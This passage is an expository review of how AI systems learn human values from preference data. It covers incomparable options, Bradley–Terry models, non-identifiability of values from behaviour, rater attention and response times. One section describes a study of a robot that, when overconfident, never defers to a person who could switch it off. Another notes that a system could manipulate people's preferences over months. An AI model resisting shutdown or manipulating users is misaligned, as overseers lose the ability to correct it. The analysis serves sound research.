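Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that people can also reflect on the evidence about order effects. Someone who knows about these effects can go through the cases again in another order and see whether they reach the same conclusion. This check is useful, but if each order leads to a different set of coherent views, knowing about the effect doesn't show which set to prefer.

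The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing two equilibria back to the point where they diverged and asking whether one of them depends on a worse decision. If both routes still look sound, he concludes that the two views are equally justified. This is a problem for a developer who defined the correct answer as the one people would give after reflection, because there are now two correct answers and the chatbot can send only one reply.

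A further problem is that someone who starts with an unshakeable conviction that random killing is a duty could make all their principles fit it. Defenders reply that this person no more discredits the method than a scientist determined to deny climate change discredits the scientific method. The comparison seems fair, but someone then has to judge which starting points are unreasonable, and the method provides no outside judge.

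### Whether a rational self lies beneath the errors

Economists have a similar idea, which they call preference purification. When people's choices are inconsistent, economists try to work out what those people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

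An experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler illustrates the problem. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Everyone was deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, yet the median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

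Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do and how much pleasure the cake would give. To rank them, he also needs to know how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth, and there may be no fact or calculation that settles this. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, and Joe's choice would still depend on the display even if all his errors were removed.

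Defenders of purification reply that economists can identify mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If someone who cares about their health regrets every sugar binge, that is good evidence that the binges are mistakes by their own standards. Infante and colleagues themselves accept some cases of this kind. For example, when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers who pick a more expensive tariff have presumably made a mistake, because they would rather pay less.

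Consistency alone doesn't determine a correct value, because a student could consistently value the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12. A defender who defines purified preferences as consistent ones, however the person arrives at them, would therefore have to accept either value. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante and colleagues examine, accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options. Even if economists can do without the inner agent, they can't assume that every question has an answer that people's errors conceal.

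### Deciding what counts as ideal

Before asking what someone would choose under ideal conditions, a developer has to define those conditions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for aligning AI systems and institutions together, points out that preferences alone can't show what counts as "full information" or which circumstances distort a choice, so defining the conditions also requires value judgements that don't come from those preferences.

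For example, Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. A developer who considers hunger a distortion would use the answers people gave after lunch. But if the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, a hungry person may better predict how much they will want it.

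Rawls's requirement that people not be upset isn't neutral either, since grief might distort a comparison of two kidney patients or help someone see what is at stake. Nor is a requirement of full information. A person deciding whether to eat meat could read statistics about slaughterhouses or spend a day in one. Both would inform them accurately, but might lead them to different conclusions. If so, the developer's choice of conditions partly determines the answer that reflection is supposed to discover.

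### Two careers, neither of them better

Some questions may have no single best answer even under ideal conditions. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers test for this with the small-improvement argument. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) applies the argument to decisions with several objectives and calls incomparable options "incommensurable".

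Suppose someone could become a vet or a translator, with a salary of £40,000 either way, and after long thought finds neither career better. A translating job that paid £500 more would clearly be better than the original one, so if the original were exactly as good as being a vet, the better-paid job would be better than being a vet. But most people who were torn between the two careers would still be torn after the raise, and in that case the careers were not equally good to begin with.

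The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can often still be compared. A translating job that pays only £15,000 is clearly worse than being a vet, so those two options are comparable. Chang holds that a change as small as a £500 raise can't make comparable options incomparable. On her view, the careers are therefore still comparable after fifty such raises, when the salary is £40,000, although neither is better and they are not equal. She concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity, and says that such options are "on a par".

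The chain of raises is open to doubt, because a similar argument would show that removing grains of sand one at a time never stops a heap from being a heap. Parity is still an attractive idea, because people do weigh up such careers and don't feel that the options have nothing in common. Chang also thinks that people can respond to a hard choice by committing to one option. Wang agrees that deliberation can give someone a preference they lacked, even if they learn no new facts. On this view, the would-be vet doesn't discover that being a vet was better all along.

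Ignorance can cause the same hesitation. Someone who doesn't know how often vets work at night may be unable to choose, then decide easily once they find out. The small-improvement argument can't rule this out by itself. A person who suspects that one career is better by the equivalent of £5,000, but doesn't know which, will still be undecided if £500 is added to either one. A better test is to supply the missing facts. Wang discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his elderly mother. Knowing exactly what he would achieve in the war and how much his mother would suffer probably wouldn't have settled the matter. A minority of philosophers still think that one option is always at least as good as the other in such cases, and that we just can't know which. Even if they are right, a developer has no answer to train on if nobody can ever find out.

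Vagueness is hard to separate from incomparability. "Bald" is vague because some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If "better career" is vague in the same way, the statement that being a vet is better than some other career may be neither true nor false, whereas if the two careers are incomparable, it is false. Making a vague question more precise could settle it, for example by asking which career is better for someone who puts free time first. But to decide whether that is the right question, the person choosing would have to decide how much free time matters, which is what made the choice hard.

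### What a forced choice records

Wang draws on a model by Hájek and Rabinowicz, in which options are incomparable when it is reasonable to prefer either. The person is like a jury whose members all weigh the same considerations, but weigh them differently. Suppose our career chooser rates the two jobs as follows:

| Career | Meaning | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Vet | 8 | 4 |
| Translator | 5 | 7 |

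They think it reasonable to give meaning any weight from 0.3 to 0.8, with the remaining weight on free time. At 0.8, being a vet scores 7.2 and translating scores 5.4, while at 0.3, translating scores 6.4 and being a vet scores 5.2. So neither job is better, but a pairwise comparison doesn't offer that answer.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models such a person as settling on a weight each time they choose, with the weight varying from one occasion to the next. If the weight on meaning follows a bell curve with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it will be above the break-even point of 0.5, and the person will choose the vet's job, about 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model will then score that job ln(69/31), or about 0.8, higher than the other. Someone with a mild but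 definite preference for being a vet could produce the same score.

The model also makes wrong predictions. Suppose the person is also offered a slightly improved vet's job, rated 8.1 for meaning and 4.1 for free time. The person always chooses it over the original vet's job, because it is better in both respects, but chooses it over translating only about 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a job that beats the original vet's job even 99% of the time must be much more valuable than the original, so it should also beat translating more than 99% of the time.

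This person will seem irrational, because they choose one career on Monday and the other on Tuesday with no new information. Yet they would never choose a job that was worse in both respects. They are inconsistent only because they have to choose between the two careers. The kidney studies are compatible with this explanation, because people were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient. But participants who were unsure how much each fact should count could have behaved the same way, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation is right.

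Benavoli and colleagues show that a person could lose control of a robot that mistakes them for irrational. In their simplified game, a robot learns from a person's past choices and then proposes an action. It can carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve the action or switch the robot off. If the robot is certain what the person wants but thinks the person makes errors, it never defers, because it has nothing to learn by deferring and the person might wrongly overrule it. If a developer had forced a perfectly rational person to choose between incomparable options, that person would look error-prone to this robot, and it would never defer to them.

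If the person can report that options are incomparable, the robot learns a separate scale for each consideration. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is then never a clearly worse choice. The result doesn't cover cases where the person makes errors and the robot is certain what they want. A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty may defer in either case, so the danger comes from combining forced choices with overconfidence.

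Forced choices also hide the difference between conflict and indifference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) contrasts a trolley that must hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers with one that must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. People might split evenly on both, even though they have powerful reasons on each side of the first choice and none on either side of the second. An AI system that learned only that the options had equal scores would treat the first choice as if it were as trivial as the second.

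When a respondent says that two options can't be compared, that answer still needs interpreting. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats incomparability as a separate response, but lists incomplete data and ambiguous requests among its causes. Wang doubts that most respondents could distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty.

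Some questions lack an answer because they are too narrow. Flanigan and Si point out that people can care about how a decision rule treats everyone overall, which no single case reveals. Suppose a hospital has ten kidneys and ten pairs of equally suitable patients, each pair with one patient from the north of a city and one from the south. A respondent who wants each half of the city to receive five kidneys has no preference within any pair, so their answers would give northern and southern patients equal scores. A system that always broke ties in favour of the north would match those scores perfectly but give all ten kidneys to the north. They prove that comparisons of single cases can completely miss some concerns of this kind.

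### Alternatives to preferences

These problems have led some researchers to argue that AI systems should aim at something other than people's preferences, which would be a considerable change for the field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

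Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A good careers adviser, for example, explains what each career would involve and helps the client think, without having to know which career is better. An AI system can follow the same norm even though the client's question has no single answer.

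Wang objects that the norms for a role can themselves conflict. An assistant's role might require both honesty and tact, which brings back the problem of the dull novel. The objection is strongest when a system can't leave the decision to someone else. A careers adviser can just explain the options, but a system that allocates livers has to decide who gets each one. Wang also worries that finding the right norms would depend more on experts, and so be less democratic than collecting ordinary people's choices.

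Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which would record what people care about and why. A list of preferences can show that someone chose work over time with friends, but not whether they were ambitious or under pressure from their family. A thick model would distinguish these motives. If someone values honesty because it allows people to trust each other, a system could use that reason to apply the value in situations they had never considered. Thick models would also represent shared norms. Edelman and colleagues think that written principles such as OpenAI's Model Spec lack this structure, because they don't commit to any account of what a value is.

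Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The models would also need rules for telling a value from a passing taste or an addiction, so they rely on outside value judgements much as idealised preferences do. Edelman and colleagues prefer to make these judgements openly, which is an improvement because others can then dispute them. But any plausible rule would count both honesty and kindness as genuine values, and a thick model would still need a way to decide what to do when they conflict.

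*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) focuses on how preferences change. It describes preferences in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. One morning, a student vet might want to stay in bed, aim to pass an exam, see themselves as someone who finishes things, and care about animals. These layers shift with experience, including the experience of being asked about them. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Someone who had to choose between the moss and the beetle, and picked the beetle, could become fonder of it as a result.

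Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want those preferences to stay coherent and well informed, to be ones people endorse on reflection, and to develop without manipulation. Their proposal addresses the danger that a system could make its job easier by changing what people want. The other two proposals largely leave this danger aside.

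Their conditions still face the earlier difficulties. If the order in which someone hears arguments affects what they endorse, an AI system that chooses the order can influence the result and still obtain their sincere approval. Over a year of friendly conversations, it could turn our undecided career chooser into a contented vet or translator. Kanwal and Tran's limit on manipulation should rule out some ways of doing this, but advice is hard to distinguish from manipulation when the person had no settled preference for the system to respect.

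## Why more answers alone do not separate values from errors

The undecided career chooser had no settled preference that a question could uncover. But people with settled values also make mistakes when they answer, and more answers won't cancel out mistakes that are biased in the same direction. The developer therefore faces a question of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one conclusion.

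### Three readings of the same choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of a person's reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the person's values, here for actions instead of replies. The planner is whatever turns those values into actions, including the person's skill, biases and bad habits. An observer has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

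Suppose an office worker takes the stairs from Monday to Thursday and the lift on Friday. Most people would guess that the worker wants to keep fit but gives in to tiredness at the end of the week. Three odder readings fit just as well:

| Reading | What the worker wants | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | The stairs from Monday to Thursday, the lift on Friday | Always picks what they want |
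| Always errs | The lift from Monday to Thursday, the stairs on Friday | Always picks what they don't want |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows this routine whatever they want |

All of these readings predict the same behaviour in every future week, so watching for longer won't rule any of them out. Watching the worker in other buildings won't necessarily help either, because each reading can be extended to cover whatever the worker does there. Yet an AI system would give very different help depending on which reading it accepted. If it thought the worker wanted to keep fit, it might suggest the stairs on Friday. If it thought the worker always erred, it would steer them into the lift for most of the week.

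Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, it is enough to choose the planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

An AI system can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. The regret of a course of action is how much worse it turns out than the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the system has to choose the stairs or the lift for the worker, and each is worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which comes from picking an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a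 coin lowers the average regret in that case only to 1, and favouring either option raises it if the other is the one worth 1.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function together. A short program can work out someone's behaviour from that pair, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The three odd readings come close to this minimum. A program for the "indifferent" one, for example, needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two that tells the planner to ignore everything else.

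Favouring simpler explanations also does not separate a reading from its opposite. We can negate the reward function in the sensible reading of the office worker and have the planner negate it again before using it. The program is barely longer and produces the same behaviour, but under this reading the worker hates being fit.

The sensible reading of a person's choices is probably more complicated than the odd ones, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people's values would have to include how strong that effect was for each person and product, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Observers from different cultures also explain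 the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the explanation contains information the behaviour doesn't.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading is written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as inserting a minus sign, have short programs. This requirement seems fair, although they accept that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

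A more serious objection is that the argument may prove too much, because the same ambiguity exists in physics and physicists manage despite it. They split the motion of the planets into laws and starting positions, but a program of about the same length could treat the whole history as one law and leave the starting positions blank. Both descriptions predict the same eclipses, so a physicist who only wants predictions can use either. A system that acts on someone's behalf needs more than predictions, because it would do opposite things under opposite readings of that person's answers.

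### From behaviour to answers

An answer to a question is also behaviour, so it can have more than one explanation. A respondent who picks the honest reply about the dull novel might value honesty, might value kindness but have misjudged which reply was kinder, or might always click the option on the left. Asking "Did you mean that?" produces another answer, which the developer also has to interpret.

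Nobody seriously thinks that respondents report the opposite of what they value on every question, but a developer can't rule this out from the answers alone. People often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. From this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue it. One such assumption, which is good in most cases, is that people usually prefer the option they choose.

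RLHF normally makes a much stronger assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks the worse option depends only on how much worse it is. Raters can easily break this rule without being perverse, for example by skimming.

### Close differences and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who have limited time and don't notice everything that matters:

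log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.4 for a 60–40 split. The values are those the rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. Attention measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice, and is zero if the rater can't see the difference. The default covers other influences, such as position on the screen or a liking for bullet points. If there is no default and attention is the same for every comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

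The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it seems worth the effort. Attention should therefore be low where checking takes a lot of effort. Xing's formula is a simplification inspired by the theory and doesn't strictly follow from it.

Suppose raters compare two summaries of a medical leaflet that differ only in style. The better one is worth 0.1 more, and attention is 4 because anyone can see the difference. In another pair, one summary leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. The complete one is worth 4 more, but attention is 0.1 because few raters know to look for the interaction. Multiplying the value difference by attention gives log-odds of 0.4 for both pairs, so 60% of raters choose the better summary in each. Xing calls the first comparison hard because the options are close, and the second hard because the difference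 is hidden. A Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs the same score gap, so training a chatbot on the scores would reward mentioning the drug interaction no more than improving the style.

More answers help only slowly when attention is low. Suppose a developer wants to identify the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error, and the true difference between them is 1. Even with no default and a known level of attention, under Xing's bound the developer needs at least 324 answers when attention is 0.1 and at least 32,400 when it is 0.01, and no number is enough when it is zero.

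A default can make extra answers useless. Suppose the summary that omits the drug interaction sounds more confident, which gives the complete summary a default of −0.8. The log-odds of choosing the complete summary are then −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so only 40% of raters choose it. Collecting more answers would only make the estimate of that 40% more precise.

Xing proves that comparisons can't separate value, attention and defaults, however many the developer collects. A 60–40 split in favour of A could arise in any of these ways:

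| Value of A minus value of B | Attention | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | Any | 0.4 | 0.4 |

These rows resemble the readings of the office worker, but they require nothing more unusual than a rater who prefers a confident tone. If the developer could rule out defaults, only the first row would remain possible. The majority would then be right about which option is better, but the developer still would not know by how much.

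### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

A Bradley–Terry model can rank options wrongly even when the majority picks the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, replies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B and C might be short replies in the same format, so raters easily see that B is better, while A might be a long reply whose advantages take careful reading to notice.

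| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

No set of scores can match all three log-odds, so training can only fit them approximately. If the scores put A 0.4 above B and B 2 above C, they must put A 2.4 above C, but the log-odds of A beating C are only 0.4.

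Least squares gives a good approximation to that compromise when the log-odds are small. In units of 0.4, the gaps to match are 1, 1 and 5. Set C's score to 0 and call the other scores *a* and *b*. The best fit minimises

(a − b − 1)² + (a − 1)² + (b − 5)²

At the minimum, a small change in either score does not change the total, so 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4. The solution is a = 8/3 and b = 10/3, so B ranks first. Multiplying by 0.4 gives scores of about 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B.

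These log-odds aren't especially small, so the approximation is rough. An exact Bradley–Terry fit gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, which still puts B first. The model predicts that 53% of raters will choose B over A, although 60% choose A.

As with hidden context, this happens because the model ranks replies by their total win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for a total of 120%. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for a total of 128%. B ranks above A because its advantage over C is obvious.

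The ranking also depends on how often the developer asks each question. If the developer asked people to compare B and C less than about half as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first. The developer could avoid the reversal here by looking directly at the majorities, since a majority prefers A to each rival. But this works only because the example has no defaults, and majorities can be wrong, as with the summary that left out the drug interaction.

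### Looking for loops

A developer can detect this problem without knowing the true values. If every reply has a single score, the gaps around any loop of comparisons must cancel out, because (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no single set of scores can fit these comparisons. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if every loop adds up to zero.

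Raters can pass the test even when their scores reflect something other than value. If they always add the same bonus for a confident tone, the bonus cancels out around every loop and becomes part of the scores. Attentive raters can also fail the test. The interviewee who considered dependants only when two kidney patients would gain similar years of life could make circular choices while paying close attention.

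Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Single scores left 4.2% of the pattern in the log-odds unexplained (measured by their squares). If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, chance would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. The same measure is 31% in the example with replies A, B and C, so the loops on Chatbot Arena are probably real but small.

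Inattention may not cause the loops. Each model answered many different prompts, and voters had different needs, so pooling their votes could create loops even if every voter was careful. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits Xing's theory because code is hard to judge, but mathematics is also hard to judge and showed no excess. Dividing the data by subject left too few votes for a firm conclusion. The overall result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The small size of the loops is only mildly reassuring, because voters can all share a bias without creating any loops.

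### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

One way forward is to assume something about how people err and use that assumption to infer their values from their answers. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) examines a modest version, which estimates how reliably someone picks the better option instead of assuming a standard level. It uses simulated people with various biases to compare this approach with one that is given the true bias. In Xing's terms, the estimated level is a single number for attention, which could describe a rater who is careless throughout but not one who notices bad grammar and misses drug interactions.

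If a developer knows exactly how someone errs, the errors can be informative, just as wavering can reveal that a decision is close. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible sets of goals, which differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their goals, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those goals. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A program that knew they planned only three steps ahead learned about as much from their behaviour as it would from ruling out two of the four sets of goals.

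The opposite happened when the program used the wrong model of how people err. When it treated a consistent bias as random error, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored people's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if the assumed strength was wrong.

This is a good reason to study how raters err, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because they could not check a program's inferences against a real person's true goals. If researchers were wrong about which biases affect people, they could also infer the wrong goals and never find out.

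The assumption also determines how much a developer can learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Suppose a developer assumes only that the viewer's choices become, on average, about as good as always choosing the best kind. The developer can then conclude that the viewer likes no other kind more than thrillers, though the viewer might like every kind equally. The developer also can't tell how much the viewer likes thrillers or how comedies compare with westerns.

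Suppose instead that the developer assumes the viewer's choices eventually follow a formula like Bradley–Terry, with a known level of noise. As the viewer makes more choices, the developer can use how often they pick each kind of film to estimate how much they like it compared with the others. To learn more from the same list of films, the developer has to make stronger assumptions about the viewer.

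### Looking at how people decide

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has an excellent hand. Only a very unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She might want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will.

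If we could see that she was thinking about the cards and ignoring Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Even then, we would need to know which of her thoughts were about the cards. Researchers can't read raters' thoughts, but they can record some traces of the decision, such as how long it took.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that choices alone can't reveal preferences without assumptions about how the noise is distributed, but that these assumptions are unnecessary if response times meet a certain condition. Later work applies related ideas to reward models. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a method which adapts to new people from a few of their choices can't always work, and that this limit disappears when response times are added. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops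 a training method that tolerates small errors in the model of how long people take to choose.

Many of these methods use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which represents a decision as a marker that moves randomly along a line but tends to drift towards the better option. The person answers when the marker reaches a threshold on either side. The marker drifts faster when the difference in value between the options is larger, so the answer comes sooner. If the thresholds are 1 unit from the start, the average decision takes 0.76 units of time when the difference in value is 1, and 0.1 when it is 10.

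In the painkiller question, the 40 respondents who strongly opposed the full answer should therefore have answered much faster than the 60 who mildly favoured it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to estimate the average strength of people's preferences. It proves that, if the drift-diffusion model is right, the estimate approaches the true average as more answers come in, even if each person answers anonymously and only once.

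The paper uses 13,793 choices by 98 people, each between a smaller sum now and $10 later, to test how well the method estimates the average weights people give to money and delay. If we draw the two weights as an arrow, the estimate that used response times pointed within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone. The target came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so the result doesn't show that either method found what these people valued.

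The method assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. A hasty person whose thresholds are only half a unit away takes 0.23 units of time to choose between options whose values differ by 1. Someone with the usual thresholds would be that fast only if the difference were about 4.3, so the method would overestimate the strength of the hasty person's preference. Standard datasets for training chatbots don't include response times, so developers can't yet check how much this matters.

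Xing suggests that response times could also help tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters missed. As evidence, Xing uses an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers set the angles, so they knew the true difference each time. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference.

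But this experiment varied the size of the difference, not how hard it was to notice. In the drift-diffusion model, a large difference that raters barely notice produces the same weak drift as a small one they see clearly, so raters decide slowly in both cases. A rater who never thinks about drug interactions may also quickly choose the more confident summary, and that speed would look like a strong preference. Response times therefore seem more useful for measuring how strongly raters felt about what they noticed than for finding what they missed.

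Eye movements may help with that, since they show where someone looked. In the bars experiment, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. But people may look longer at an option because they are about to choose it, so this doesn't show that looking changed their minds.

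### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an AI system could detect a person's bias by changing that person's situation. Suppose half of a restaurant's meals are good, but one customer remembers half of the bad ones as good. This customer remembers 75% of the meals as good, and will behave exactly like an unbiased customer of a restaurant where 75% really are. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only where people eat can do no better than guess which customer is biased, however long the observer watches.

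An observer can test for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In the simplest version, the system makes a person's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and returns to it. In simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which never overrides what people choose, needed 27 rounds.

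This test misses some biases. If someone remembers every bad meal correctly but forgets some of the good ones, forcing more bad meals does not reveal the bias. Biechy and colleagues also doubt that the method would suit real users, who would probably leave long before the sixteenth failure. They argue that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and recommend using evidence that people can check, with their consent and where little is at stake.

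Survey researchers can intervene more mildly by changing the question. Suppose 70% of raters choose reply A when it appears on the left, but only 45% when it appears on the right. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.20. If raters simply favour the left and are otherwise equally attentive, averaging the two removes the effect of position and gives 0.32, so about 58% would choose A. Position shifts the log-odds by about 0.52, up when A is on the left and down when it is on the right. Swapping the replies won't remove a preference for A's confident tone, because the tone moves with the reply.

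### Which assumptions a developer can test

Developers can test their assumptions about raters' attention by using questions with known answers. They could take an accurate summary, add a false claim to a copy, and ask raters which version is more accurate. If only 60% choose the original, the developer knows that the difference was hard to notice rather than small. Response times on the same questions would show whether raters who miss the error answer quickly or slowly. The results might not apply to other kinds of error, but using them would be better than assuming that attention is the same everywhere.

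The same test is much harder for values. To plant a known amount of unkindness in a reply, developers would first have to decide how bad each unkind remark was, which is what they were trying to learn from the raters' answers. They can still measure whether a warning, a different order or more time changes people's choices, but to call the new choices better, they have to assume that people judge more accurately under the new conditions.

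That assumption is often reasonable. If raters switch to the complete summary once someone points out the drug interaction, almost everyone would agree that the raters had missed something. It is less clear what to conclude when a rater picks the flattering reply about the dull novel at a glance, but the honest one after ten minutes' thought. The rater may have corrected a mistake, or may just have talked themselves out of their first answer. If a thousand more raters did the same, the developer would know more precisely how often people switch, but not which of their answers to train on.

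## Better questions, and what to do with answers that stay ambiguous

A different question might help when more answers to the same one don't. The best question depends on what went wrong with the first. It should supply the missing fact if the person lacked one, or let them say so if they are torn between two values.

### Asking for the missing fact

When a question leaves out context, a developer or an AI system can ask for it, but must choose what to ask. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, 2022) describes a system that learns to pick the question whose possible answers would change the moral judgement most. If someone says they lied to a friend, the system might ask why, since a lie that protects the friend's life may be acceptable. Human evaluators found the system's questions more relevant and informative than those of competing systems.

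In the painkiller example, suppose 95% of raters would favour the full answer for a nurse and 5% for a distressed teenager. Learning who the user is could then change support by 90 percentage points. If the brand of painkiller changes support only from 60% to 58%, asking about it is of little use. But a system can make this calculation only if it can already predict how people would judge each case, so it may overlook facts whose importance it has never learned. The user's answer may also be false, since the teenager can claim to be a nurse.

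A developer can also choose comparisons that target what a system has yet to learn. Someone showing a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may steer carefully around the stove but pay little attention to how close the knife passes to people. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) detects which features of the task the person neglected. The robot then asks the person to choose between routes that differ in those features, and tells them what to look at. In simulations with few questions, this targeting beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved what the robot learned.

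Telling raters where to look should help when they overlook something, such as a drug interaction. It is riskier when the question is how much each consideration matters, because a rater who hears "please focus on honesty" will probably give honesty more weight than they otherwise would. The simulated people in Merker and colleagues' experiments ignore every feature that the robot's explanation leaves out, and real raters might do something similar.

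### Asking what people pay attention to

Another approach is to ask about the values behind a choice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) introduced moral graph elicitation and tried it with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked a hard question that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

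People often begin with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer then asks about their own past choices and what they attended to when making them. It turns the answers into a "values card", which lists what someone attends to when they act on a value. This helps with vague criteria, because people who use the same word can end up with different cards. One person who values honesty might attend to how strong their evidence is, while another attends to how a listener could misunderstand them.

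To connect the cards, participants read short AI-written stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another. They say whether this person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. An algorithm called PageRank then ranks the values, giving more credit for arrows from highly ranked values. If some people think value A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score.

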